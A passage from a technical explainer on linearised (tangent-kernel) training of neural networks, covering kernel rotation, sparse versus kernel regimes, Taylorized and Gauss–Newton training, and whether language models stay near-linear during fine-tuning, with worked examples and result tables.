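With all four weights at 1, the tangent kernel is 2x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′, so the two inputs count equally. Suppose the correct answer is 3x₁ + x₂ and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Full training raises a₁ and b₁ to √3 and leaves the other two weights alone. The kernel becomes 6x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′, so an error on x₁ now produces a correction three times as strong.

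Rotation speeds up fitting. In the linearised model, the error on x₁ decays at a constant relative rate and falls by 99% by ηt = 2.3, where η is the learning rate and t the training time. In the real network, the rate rises as the weights grow, and the error falls by 99% by ηt = 0.95.

### Why rotation can reduce accuracy

Gradient descent rotates the kernel towards the training labels, including any accidental pattern in them. To separate this effect from the rest of training, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained three models to predict the 400th eigenfunction: an ordinary ResNet-18, its linearisation at the starting weights, and a linear model whose Jacobian came from the trained ResNet-18.

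The network fitted the training labels much faster than the linearisation at the starting weights. The linear model with the trained Jacobian was also fast, but its accuracy on new images was about as low as the network's and much lower than that of the linearisation at the starting weights. The rotated kernel therefore accounts for both the speed and the lost accuracy. Taking the Jacobian after only a few epochs of training was enough to lower accuracy sharply. On CIFAR2, however, rotation greatly improved the test accuracy of some models.

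### What pretraining changes

Pretraining has already rotated the network's kernel towards the pretraining labels. If the new task has similar labels, they align well with the kernel from the start, and linearised training can benefit from this without having to rotate the kernel itself.

High alignment also makes a smaller remainder possible. Suppose the linearised model starts with outputs of zero and must reproduce a target whose values are all 1 or −1. If the target's alignment is A, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' bound implies that the displacement must be at least 1/√A long. Quadrupling the alignment halves this minimum, and halving the displacement reduces the remainder to about a quarter. Because this is only a lower bound, high alignment allows a short displacement but doesn't guarantee one. Wei and colleagues found that the labels of new tasks lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors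 of pretrained kernels, which is more direct evidence for short displacements.

Pretraining can also rotate the kernel towards distinctions that the new task doesn't need, and linearised training can't undo this. Classifying ImageNet images rarely requires telling one aircraft variant from another. This plausibly explains why linearised training recovered only about half of the fine-tuning gain on aircraft and cars.

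### A fixed kernel can need far more data

Theory can show how much data a fixed kernel wastes in a case simple enough to solve. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a network with d inputs and two weights per input:

f(x) = Σᵢ (pᵢ² − qᵢ²)xᵢ

The network is linear in x, with coefficients βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ². All weights start at the same value c, so every coefficient starts at zero. The correct answer depends on only r of the d coordinates of x, and the training inputs are random.

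The derivatives of f with respect to pᵢ and qᵢ are 2cxᵢ and −2cxᵢ, so the tangent kernel at the start is 8c² times the ordinary inner product of two inputs. This kernel weights all d input coordinates equally, so linearised training finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

Without noise, this fit is the projection of the true coefficients onto the space spanned by the n training inputs. A random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space keeps, on average, a share n/d of a vector's squared length. With d = 10,000 input coordinates and n = 500 examples, 95% of the squared error remains. The linearised model needs on the order of d examples, even if only five coordinates matter.

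Training the real network works differently because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight. Weights therefore grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how strongly their input correlates with the remaining error. Suppose one weight grows at twice the rate of another. If both start at 0.001, the slower one has reached only 0.03 when the faster one reaches 1. If both start at 0.5, the slower one has reached 0.71 at that point. Small starting values therefore favour solutions in which only a few coefficients are large.

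As c approaches zero, the trained network converges to the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. When r of the d inputs are relevant, this fit generalises well with on the order of r·log d examples. With five relevant inputs out of 10,000, r·log d is about 46, so the network needs some constant multiple of 46 examples, whereas the fixed kernel needs thousands.

Woodworth and colleagues also show that the starting value c determines which solution training approaches. A moderately large c gives almost exactly the kernel solution, but getting close to the sparse one can require an exponentially small c. Practical training may therefore never come close to the sparse limit.

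The preference for sparse solutions helps only if the true coefficients are sparse. Suppose there is one training example, with input (2, 1) and correct answer 2. The fit with the smallest sum of squares has coefficients (0.8, 0.4), and the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values has (1, 0). If the true coefficients are (1, 0), the sparse fit is exact and the other has a squared error of 0.2 in its coefficients. If they are (2/3, 2/3), the sparse fit has a squared error of 0.56 and the other 0.09.

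### The same gap from a pretrained start

The network of Woodworth and colleagues starts with no information about the task. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* gives a similar network a pretrained starting point. Each coefficient is a product uᵢvᵢ, and its pretrained value is nonzero for the inputs that pretraining found useful. The new task depends on s inputs. The pretrained coefficients are zero or have the wrong sign for m of these, and are nonzero for e inputs that the new task doesn't need.

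The paper proves that, without noise, full fine-tuning finds the correct coefficients from on the order of s + e + m·log d examples. The factor log d applies only to the m missing or wrongly signed inputs. The result holds in the limit where the two layers start with weights of equal size, so that uᵢ² − vᵢ² goes to zero.

The paper compares fine-tuning with the weighted Lasso, a classical method that penalises the absolute size of coefficients. It does not compare fine-tuning with linearised training, but the linearised solution follows from the starting weights. The tangent kernel gives input i the weight uᵢ² + vᵢ². In the equal-size limit, this weight is twice the absolute value of the pretrained coefficient, so it goes to zero for every input that pretraining missed.

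Linearised training then fits as much as it can with the pretrained inputs and spreads the remainder over all the other inputs, because the kernel weights those equally. If pretraining uses p inputs, the projection argument applies to the remaining d − p, and linearised training recovers on average a share (n − p)/(d − p) of the squared length of the missing coefficients.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 inputs matter and that pretraining found 18 of them, with the right signs and no extra inputs. With 500 examples, linearised training recovers about 5% of what is missing, whereas full fine-tuning needs on the order of 20 + 2·log(10,000), or about 38, examples. Missing just two inputs in pretraining is enough to cause this gap.

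The separation disappears if pretraining found every relevant input. Linearised training then amounts to ordinary least squares on the p pretrained inputs, which recovers the coefficients exactly from p examples, even if some pretrained signs are wrong. Each wrong sign adds a log d term to the upper bound on the examples full fine-tuning needs, but this doesn't prove that fine-tuning is worse in this case, because it may need fewer examples than the bound.

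### Is feature learning the source of deep learning's advantage?

*Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) describes a common belief that deep learning's performance is largely explained by feature learning and hierarchical learning, in which simple features become the basis for complex ones. The paper also argues that classical kernel methods can do both if retrained repeatedly. If so, the advantage comes from adapting the kernel to the labels, and neural networks are only one way to do that.

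Experiments support this belief. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained networks to decide whether two symbols were the same, and found that they needed more training data as feature learning decreased. Networks with almost fixed features relied on statistical differences between "same" and "different" examples and did not learn the general concept.

Recent theory suggests a similar shortfall for models that learn from examples in their input. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed nonlinear features to one that learns its features, on targets that depend on a single direction of the input. If the fixed features are polynomials of degree p in d inputs, the fixed-feature learner needs far more than d²ᵖ pretraining examples, while the feature learner needs far more than d². With 100 inputs and p = 2, those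 thresholds are 100 million and 10,000. However, more examples in the input always improve the fixed-feature learner's predictions. They may not improve the feature learner's, because its final layer is tuned to the number of input examples used in pretraining.

More feature learning is not always better, even in simple models. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* calculates the test error of fine-tuned diagonal networks with different starting scales. At one extreme, as in linearised training, training favours the inputs that pretraining used but has no preference for using only a few of them. At the other, it favours solutions with few inputs and ignores pretraining. The paper proves that no starting scale gives the full benefit of both preferences.

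The best choice depends on how much the tasks overlap. Moving towards the sparse extreme raised the error when the new task used all the pretrained inputs, but lowered it when the new task used only a tenth of them. The calculation relies on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it.

In the paper's next experiment, a ResNet-18 was pretrained on 98 of CIFAR-100's categories and fine-tuned on the remaining two, for 50 random choices of categories. Making the early layers' starting weights smaller relative to those of the last layers, which should increase feature learning during fine-tuning, improved accuracy on new images, although the ranking of the individual scales was not always consistent.

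For very wide networks, *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) finds that transfer helps more when the pretraining task and the new task are more similar. It also finds that test error is lowest at a particular combination of two strengths, that of feature learning and that of the pull towards the pretrained weights.

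## Can higher-order terms, or linearising again during training, close the gap?

A linearised model omits the remainder and keeps its features fixed, and both shortcomings arise because it ignores the network's second and higher derivatives. One repair adds higher-order terms to the expansion. Another keeps the first-order expansion but takes it around a better point, either once, after some ordinary training, or repeatedly. Both repairs recover accuracy but give up part of the convexity.

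### Higher-order expansions

Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained expansions of first to fourth order in *Taylorized Training*. The second-order model adds one term to the linearised model, half the second derivative of the output in the direction of Δ. For example, take the network a·b·x at x = 1, with both weights starting at 1 and Δ = (0.1, 0.1). Moving the weights by rΔ gives an output of (1 + 0.1r)², which at r = 0 has value 1, first derivative 0.2 and second derivative 0.02. The second-order model therefore gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 1.21 for the full change Δ, which equals the real network's output. Deeper networks need more terms. For a·b·c·x at x = 1, moving all three weights from 1 to 2 gives 7 at second order, while the real network gives 8.

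Bai and colleagues avoid storing the second derivatives by applying the Jacobian-vector product once for each order. If the software reuses shared terms, a linear layer in an order-k model needs 2k + 1 matrix multiplications in the forward pass, which is three for the linearised model and nine for the fourth-order one.

They tested these models on CIFAR-10 with two four-layer convolutional networks (CNNs) and two WideResNets, which are residual networks with more channels per layer. They expanded every network around random starting weights. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

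| Architecture | First order (linearised) | Second order | Third order | Fourth order | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 128 channels | 41.3 | 61.6 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 81.6 |
| CNN, 512 channels | 49.0 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 76.2 | 85.9 |
| WideResNet, narrower | 50.2 | 65.8 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 88.1 |
| WideResNet, wider | 55.3 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 91.7 |

The second-order term closes between 41% and 57% of the gap to the full network. Each further order adds less, and the fourth adds at most three points. A gap of 10 to 13 points remains.

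These gaps partly reflect the training settings. Bai and colleagues trained every model with the full network's settings, including the largest learning rate at which that network trained stably. They cite about 65% as the best published accuracy for a linearised network of finite width on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues obtained that figure with a weight scaling that suits linearisation, but the corresponding full network reached only about 70% under the same conditions.

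Bai and colleagues also proved that higher-order approximations follow the real network more closely when it is wide. For a two-layer network of width m, the difference between full training and order-k training shrinks at least as fast as m to the power −k/2. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the bound at first order and cuts it to a sixteenth at fourth order. The proof covers very small gradient steps over a fixed training time, so it provides little information about the large learning rates in the experiments.

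### Why the second-order model is not convex

The convexity proof for linearised training used the fact that mixing two displacements mixes their outputs in the same proportions. Adding a squared term in the displacement Δ breaks this property. With squared loss, the training loss then becomes a fourth-degree polynomial in Δ, which can have saddles and several separate minima.

For a·b·x, the second-order expansion is the network itself, so it has the same saddle at a = b = 0 and the same two separate minima. Penalising the displacement doesn't make this loss convex everywhere. At a = b = t with target 3, the curvature in the direction where one weight rises and the other falls is 3 − t². The penalty adds λ, so the curvature is still negative wherever t² exceeds 3 + λ.

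Bai and colleagues consider this non-convexity mild. They cite earlier work showing that second-order models have a well-behaved loss surface and can learn certain simple functions from less data than linearised training needs. Even so, second-order training loses the exact solution and the single minimum of the penalised loss that linearised training has.

### Expanding after some ordinary training

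In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from random weights. At various epochs they linearised the network at its current weights and trained the linear model for 200 more epochs.

| Epochs of ordinary training before linearising | Test error of the linear model |
|---|---|
| 0 | the reference |
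| 3–4 | at most a third of the reference |
| 30–90 | about equal to that of the network after all 200 epochs |

A linear model can therefore replace the last 55–85% of training. Fort and colleagues stopped linearised training at the point of lowest test error, which makes the linear model look somewhat better than it is.

They also tested how much of the remaining gap comes from nonlinearity and how much from the learning rate. From each expansion point, they continued training the real network with a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the original. The real network beat the linear model only when the expansion point was within the first few epochs. For later expansion points, the two did about equally well, so the advantage of ordinary training came from its higher learning rate.

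The early phase is also when the tangent kernel changes fastest and when the random choice of batches most affects the result. If two copies of a network start training on different random batches within the first two or three epochs, they end up in separate regions of low loss, whereas copies that split later end up in the same region. Linearising after this phase gives a convex problem, but that problem still depends on the earlier non-convex training.

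In a similar network without batch normalisation, adding second-order terms helped at every expansion point, but the error still fell in the same way with later expansion points.

For a pretrained network, the equivalent method would be a short period of full fine-tuning on the new task, followed by linearised training. The results of Fort and colleagues support this only indirectly, because their network had already trained on the same images and labels before they linearised it, whereas pretrained weights usually come from a different task.

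### Repeated linearisation is the Gauss–Newton method

Instead of choosing one later point, we can keep renewing the expansion. We linearise at the current weights, solve the convex problem, add the displacement to the weights and linearise again. With squared loss and no penalty, this is the Gauss–Newton method, an old algorithm for nonlinear least squares:

θ_next = θ + Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(Y − f)

Here J and f are the Jacobian and outputs of the real network at the current weights θ. The displacement is the smallest exact fit described earlier, and the formula holds whenever JJᵀ has an inverse.

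The table shows three steps for a·b·x with x = 1 and target 3.

| Step | Weights before | Jacobian | Displacement | Weights after | Output of the real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (−0.25, −0.25) | (1.75, 1.75) | 3.06 |
| 3 | (1.75, 1.75) | (1.75, 1.75) | (−0.018, −0.018) | (1.732, 1.732) | 3.0003 |

The first step trains the linearised model and loads the resulting weights into the original network. This overshoots by 1. The second step corrects most of the overshoot because it uses the Jacobian at the new weights.

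Each step solves a convex problem, but the sequence of steps can still fail to converge. From (1, −1) the output is −1 and the Jacobian is (−1, 1). The smallest displacement that fits the target under the linearisation is (−2, 2), which leads to (−1, 1), where the output is again −1. The next step leads back to (1, −1), so the method alternates between the two points forever.

A line search tries several fractions of each step on the real network and keeps the best. From (1, 1), taking 71% of the first step gives an output of 2.91, while the full step gives 4. The line search doesn't help from (1, −1). The best fraction there is one half, which leads to (0, 0), where the Jacobian is zero and no further step is possible.

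Linearising more often within a step also reduces the error. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026), a paper on removing particular knowledge from language models, updates the attention layer in each transformer block, then recomputes the Jacobian before updating the feed-forward layer, whose input has changed. In the two-weight network, suppose a moves from 1 to 2 to cover half of the error. With the old Jacobian, b would also move to 2 and the output would be 4. With the new one, b moves to 1.5 and the output is 3, exactly the target.

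### Why drop the network's curvature?

Newton's method minimises the second-order expansion of the real loss, so it keeps the second derivatives that Gauss–Newton drops. Keeping them does not always help. At (1, 1) in the example, the real loss has zero curvature in the direction where both weights grow equally, so Newton's method has no finite step, while Gauss–Newton moves to (2, 2).

In *Error whitening*, Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) compared Gauss–Newton with Newton's method on small networks. When the task was to fit a two-dimensional function under a fourth-power loss, Gauss–Newton reached a loss and an error orders of magnitude lower than Newton's method, Adam or Muon (a recent optimiser for weight matrices) did. On a difficult differential equation, Newton's method failed to train even with twice as many iterations.

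They explain the advantage through the tangent kernel, whose eigenvalues set the rates at which gradient descent removes errors. In the earlier example with two similar images, these were 1.9 and 0.1. A Gauss–Newton step cancels the eigenvalues, so with small steps and squared loss, both errors shrink at the same rate. Newton's method adds curvature, which makes the rates unequal again.

Fitting every pattern at the same rate may have a drawback. Jacot and colleagues argued that patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, and these patterns are no longer fitted last.

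### When every batch gets its own linear model

Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024), in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization*, tested exact Gauss-Newton steps on larger networks, with 12 million weights for handwritten digits and 147 million for CIFAR-10. They used reversible networks, in which each layer's input can be recovered from its output, so finding the required inverse of the Jacobian takes little compute.

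On a fixed set of 1,024 images, Gauss–Newton fitted the training data much faster than Adam or stochastic gradient descent. On the full datasets, in batches of 1,024 images, it progressed well at first but then stalled, even on the training loss, and Adam reached lower training and test loss. Each Gauss–Newton step reduced the loss on its own batch more than the other optimisers' steps did, but the improvement didn't carry over to other batches.

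The tangent kernel and the network's internal features hardly changed during these runs. Linearising again during training therefore allows feature learning but doesn't guarantee it. The problem persisted with smaller learning rates, weight decay, a regularised inverse or initial training with Adam.

Each step in these experiments had to satisfy only 10,240 equations (1,024 images with 10 categories each) using 147 million weights. A linear model with so many more weights than equations can fit a batch without learning anything that applies to other images.

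### Repeated linearisation of language models

The largest experiment uses far more data for each linear model. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, trained transformers with 45 million and 150 million weights on web text. They started from a network already trained on 5% of the data with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. At each outer step they linearised the network and trained the linear model with many small steps of Muon. They then moved the real weights, using a line search to choose how far.

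With cross-entropy, the linearised loss is convex but not quadratic, so there are two versions of the method. Generalised Gauss–Newton also replaces the loss with its second-order expansion in the outputs. Prox-linear keeps the full cross-entropy loss on the linearised network, so it is linearised training as defined earlier, restarted at each new set of weights. The two performed about equally well, but only generalised Gauss–Newton needed a line search.

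Abreu and colleagues measured the reduction in steps by counting how many outer steps the 150-million-weight model needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25, using batches so large that bigger ones would no longer help.

| Method | Steps to reach a loss of 3.25 |
|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | 54 |
| Gauss–Newton, each layer linearised separately | 78 |
| SOAP | 292 |
| Muon | about 16 times as many as Gauss–Newton |

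SOAP, like K-FAC, approximates the curvature one layer at a time. The layerwise version of Gauss–Newton also ignores interactions between layers, but computes the curvature within each layer much more accurately. Most of the saving over SOAP therefore comes from estimating the curvature within layers more accurately.

Gauss–Newton reduces the number of outer steps, but not the amount of computation. Each outer step used 240 million tokens (pieces of words) in inner batches of about 131,000, so it contained about 1,800 Muon steps on the linear model. The 54 outer steps therefore contained nearly 100,000 inner steps. Abreu and colleagues report a slowdown of roughly 1.5 times, but in their main comparison on a fixed amount of data, Gauss–Newton runs took one to three days on four processors, while ordinary runs took 6 to 20 hours on one.

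### How far does one linear model carry?

In that comparison, the network also rarely needed to be linearised again. Abreu and colleagues trained the 150-million-weight model on 3 billion tokens with different batch sizes. With the largest batches, of 120 million tokens, the whole run used only 20 linear models, each trained for about 900 Muon steps, and reached a loss of 3.45. AdamW reached 3.4 on the same amount of data when it updated the real network every 1.2 million tokens, or about 2,500 times. With 120-million-token batches, AdamW's loss stayed above 4.4.

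At this scale, one linear model can therefore be used for hundreds of optimiser steps before it has to be replaced. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, or about 30 inner steps per linear model, Gauss–Newton did no better than SOAP.

Neither version solved the linearised problem to convergence. Each linear model was trained for only one pass over its batch. Abreu and colleagues found that the choice of inner optimiser mattered, and that it helped to start each inner run from the point the previous run had reached before the line search shortened the step. Both findings suggest that the inner runs stopped short of the minimum. More complete solutions might save further outer steps, or might overfit their batches as in the reversible networks. How often to linearise again therefore depends on how much data each linear model is trained on as well as on how quickly the Jacobian changes.

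The transformers were early in general language training, when the weights have a long way to move. Fine-tuning usually starts much closer to a good solution, so it may need fewer linear models, perhaps only one.

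## Do language models stay close to linear when they are fine-tuned?

Language models can stay roughly linear during fine-tuning, mainly on small classification tasks that resemble what they learned in pretraining. On harder tasks, or with more training data, the linear approximation usually gets worse. Most of the direct measurements come from a model with about 125 million weights, which is small by current standards.

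### Fourteen tasks with a few examples each

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of whether language models stay close to linear when they are fine-tuned. It used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model trained to fill in blanks in text, and fourteen tasks. These include judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), sorting questions by type (TREC) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and SNLI). Training sets had 16 or 64 examples per category, and each experiment used five random training sets.

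They turned each task into a blank for the model to fill in, instead of adding a new final layer. For SST-2, they added "It was" and a blank to the end of each review, then used the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank as the scores for a positive and a negative review. This lets the pretrained model attempt the task without fine-tuning, and it classifies 79.0% of SST-2's reviews correctly.

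They set three criteria for kernel behaviour:

1. Linearised training works about as well as full fine-tuning. A classifier that uses the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights must reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.
2. After-the-fact linearisation works. It must recover at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning made over the pretrained model.
3. The features stay fixed. The kernel's entries must change by less than 200% on average during fine-tuning.

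The kernel classifier met the first criterion on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks met all three. With 16 examples per category, the kernel scored 88.3% on SST-2, compared with 89.0% for full fine-tuning. On TREC it scored 56.0%, compared with 80.3%.

The table shows full fine-tuning's lead in points, including for a smaller set of runs with 512 examples per category. Both methods use ordinary gradient descent on small batches. MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, uses the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. The other tasks use accuracy.

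| Task | 16 examples per category | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SST-5 (five levels of sentiment) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 3.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| MNLI | 6.2 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| MRPC | 0.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| TREC | 24.3 | 15.4 | 9.0 |

On most of these tasks, the gap widened as the training set grew, as it did for the image classifiers earlier. TREC is the exception, because the kernel started so far behind. The kernel also changed more during fine-tuning when there was more data. On SST-2, its entries changed by 39% on average with 16 examples per category and by 66% with 64. On MRPC, they changed by 65% and 141%.

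### How much the thresholds let through

Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The thresholds are lenient. On the customer review dataset CR, for example, fine-tuning on 16 examples per category reached 93.3%, so the kernel needed only 84.0% to count as solving the task. The pretrained model would pass without fine-tuning, since it scores 86.2%.

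The second criterion accepts very different degrees of agreement. With 64 examples per category and Adam as the optimiser, after-the-fact linearisation recovered 93% of the improvement on SST-2 and 65% on SST-5, and both pass. On MNLI it recovered 35%, and on SNLI 26%. With 16 examples per category, the linearised model did worse on both of these tasks than the pretrained model, so the expansion had broken down completely. (These shares use the pretrained model as the baseline, so they aren't comparable with the shares for image classifiers, which use a linear probe.)

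The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x can meet the second and third criteria while being far from linear. Suppose both weights start at 1 and full fine-tuning moves the output at x = 1 from 1 to 2.9. Both weights end at about 1.70, and after-the-fact linearisation gives 2.41, which recovers 74% of the change. The kernel rises from 2 to 5.8, an increase of 190%. Linearised training would move the weights to values at which the real network outputs 3.8 instead of 2.9.

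The count of 12 solved tasks is also slightly high. With 64 examples per category, the kernel's average accuracy was below 90% of fine-tuning's on three tasks: 83% on TREC, 85% on SNLI and 88% on MNLI.

### Why the prompt matters

The sentence around the blank, called a prompt, hardly affected full fine-tuning on SST-2 as long as there was a blank to fill in, but it made a large difference to the kernel. The table gives accuracies with 16 examples per category.

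| How the model receives the review | Kernel | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Followed by "It was" and a blank | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Followed by a blank only | 78.3% | 88.1% |
| No blank; new final layer, starting from a linear probe | 62.3% | 79.7% |

A linearised model can't adapt to a poor prompt, so its pretrained gradients have to be useful for the new task from the start. With a natural prompt, classifying a review becomes a case of predicting a missing word, which the model was pretrained to do.

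Malladi and colleagues blame poor prompts for several of the failures. In TREC, only a colon separates the blank from the question, which gives the model little idea of what to fill in. The kernel did better on TREC without this prompt at every training set size. With 64 examples per category, for example, it scored 81.9% without the prompt and 77.8% with it. In MNLI, the answer goes between the two sentences, and "Maybe" makes the result ungrammatical.

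Prompts don't fully explain how closely the kernel matches fine-tuning. The kernel fell well short of fine-tuning on MNLI and SNLI, where the pretrained model gets 48% and 50% with three categories. But with 64 examples per category, it reached 92% of fine-tuning's accuracy on QNLI and 97% on RTE, two-category tasks on which the pretrained model is close to guessing. If starting accuracy were decisive, the kernel should have done better on MNLI and SNLI than on QNLI and RTE. Malladi and colleagues leave this unexplained.

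### What the infinite-width theorem assumes

Malladi and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning with a prompt shows kernel behaviour in the limit of infinite width. The central assumption is that the task is "natural" for the model. A task is natural if, for every example, the slope of the loss with respect to the output before fine-tuning goes to zero as the network gets wider with the same pretraining. An infinitely wide pretrained model would therefore already answer everything correctly.

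The two-weight network shows why a small slope produces kernel behaviour. At a = b = 1 and x = 1, a gradient step with learning rate η and slope s changes both weights by −ηs, and the new output is

(1 − ηs)² = 1 − 2ηs + η²s²

Linearising drops the last term, which is ηs/2 times the size of the middle one. As s goes to zero, the dropped term becomes negligible even compared with the small change that training makes.

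The theorem therefore assumes that the model has almost nothing left to learn. It also keeps the number of training steps fixed as the width grows and requires the values inside the network to stay bounded.

Malladi and colleagues checked the main assumption by comparing RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large, which is a third wider. If the tasks were natural, the average slope should be lower in the wider model. It was lower on four of the nine tasks, the same on two and higher on three. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. But the slopes were between 0.25 and 0.56 and showed no clear trend towards zero.

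*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* also covers transformer decoders, the architecture of text-generating models, in its proof for sufficiently wide pretrained networks.

### Kernels for Adam

The tangent kernel describes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. Early in training, when the learning rate is small, the gradients hardly change from step to step, so the division leaves little more than their sign. Each weight then moves up or down by about the learning rate η. Malladi and colleagues therefore analyse sign gradient descent as a stand-in for early Adam. This method matched Adam's accuracy on many of their tasks and beat it on some.

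Suppose a training step uses one example x′ with loss slope s. The weights move by −η·sign(s)·sign(J(x′)), which changes a linearised model's output at x by −η·sign(s)·K_sign(x, x′), where

K_sign(x, x′) = J(x)·sign(J(x′))ᵀ

Swapping the two inputs changes this kernel's value. If J(x) = (3, 0.1) and J(x′) = (0.1, 2), then K_sign(x, x′) is 3.1 and K_sign(x′, x) is 2.1, while the ordinary tangent kernel is 0.5 in both directions. Standard kernel methods need a symmetric kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also tried a version that takes the signs of both gradients. The two versions gave similar results on most tasks. On TREC with 64 examples per category, however, the symmetric version scored 82.0% and the theoretically correct, asymmetric one scored 21.0%. They attribute the low score to the unusual solver the asymmetric version needs.

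The symmetric version takes much more memory. It can't use Jacobian-vector products, because taking signs requires the individual entries of each gradient.

The sign kernel is also approximate because its derivation uses one example per step, whereas the experiments used batches of two to eight. If two examples pull a weight by 3 and −1, the net pull is 2 and the weight moves by a full step, but their signs add to zero. The approximation also covers only early training, and Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work which found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

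Adam can also take a model out of the linear region when gradient descent would not. With 125 million weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, a single sign step moves the weights a distance of about 0.11, however small the remaining error is. The infinite-width theorem avoids this by assuming that the learning rate shrinks in proportion to the slope of the loss.

The news classification task AG News may be a practical example. The kernel was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam didn't show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would have solved the task in the linear region, and that the search for the most accurate run led to a larger one.

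### LoRA under linearisation

Most people who fine-tune large language models train only a small number of weights. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and replaces it with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 768 × 768 matrix with rank 8, A and B have 12,288 entries in total, compared with 589,824 in W. A usually starts at random values A0 and B at zero, so training starts exactly at the pretrained weights.

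When B has changed by ΔB and A by ΔA, the correction to W is

ΔB·(A0 + ΔA) = ΔB·A0 + ΔB·ΔA

The second term is a product of two changes, so linearising drops it. Linearised LoRA therefore trains only B, and A keeps its random starting values. For example, a single weight might start at W = 1 with A0 = 1. If training moves B from 0 to 0.5 and A to 1.5, the real weight becomes 1.75, while the linearised one becomes 1.5.

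Malladi and colleagues define LoRA with A starting at zero and B random, the reverse of the usual convention. In that case only A has a gradient at first, and linearising keeps B fixed. Their proof starts B at zero instead, but the argument works either way, with the roles of the two matrices swapped.

They use the linearisation to explain why LoRA can match full fine-tuning. Each layer's contribution to the tangent kernel is the inner product of the layer's two inputs multiplied by the inner product of the derivatives with respect to its outputs. LoRA changes the first from xᵀx′ to (A0x)ᵀ(A0x′), where A0 is its random initial projection matrix, and leaves the second unchanged. Random projections roughly preserve inner products if they keep enough dimensions, so the LoRA kernel approaches the full kernel as the rank grows.

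The guarantee needs a much higher rank than people use. For 32 training examples, with inputs and derivatives of length at most one, the formula gives a rank of about 280 to keep every kernel entry within 0.5 of its original value. The theorem gives no guarantee at rank 8, but in experiments at that rank the LoRA kernel still performed about as well as the full kernel. With 64 examples per category, both scored 89.2% on SST-2, while on QNLI the LoRA kernel scored 66.0% and the full kernel 67.3%.

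This explanation applies only where full fine-tuning itself shows kernel behaviour. Elsewhere, the product ΔB·ΔA matters, and Dayi and Chen's results on rank-one changes show that a linearised model can then have an error that training cannot remove.

*Curvature-Guided LoRA* starts both LoRA matrices, A and B, at nonzero values and subtracts their initial product from the weights, so training still begins at the pretrained point. The first-order change in the weights is then B0·ΔA + ΔB·A0, which lets both matrices train. The method picks B0 and A0 so that linearised LoRA matches the predictions of linearised full fine-tuning as closely as its rank allows.

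### Does a penalty keep fine-tuning linear?

Not every fine-tuning run stays in the linear region on its own. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues try to keep it there by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖Δ‖², on the displacement Δ of the weights. For squared loss and very small gradient steps, they prove the displacement never exceeds 2GE/λ, where E is the size of the initial error on the training set and G is the most the training outputs can change per unit of movement in the weights.

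Their bound on the difference between the training outputs of the penalised network and those of a linearised model, after training time t, is

b·(t − (1 − exp(−λt))/λ), where b = 2G²E(4LE/λ + 1)

As before, L limits how much the Jacobian can change per unit of movement. A stronger penalty reduces b, but never below 2G²E, so the bound keeps growing with training time however strong the penalty is.

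The bound grows because the proof compares the penalised network with a linearised model trained without a penalty. If λ is very large, the network hardly moves from its pretrained outputs, while the linearised model goes on to fit the data. Neither model's training error rises above E, so their outputs never differ by more than 2E. The bound exceeds 2E by time 1/G² + 1/λ at the latest, and after that it gives no information.

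For example, when the two-weight network has a target of 1.2, the network and the linearised model both reach it without a penalty. With λ = 1, the network stops at about 1.16, so the penalty creates a gap of 0.04. The bound is about 0.6 at t = 1 and 15 at t = 10.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA at rank 8, cross-entropy loss and AdamW. The penalty acted only when the gradient step was already moving the weights back towards the pretrained point. The table shows the results on SST-2. The third column is the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of its linearised counterpart, which is zero if the two give identical probabilities.

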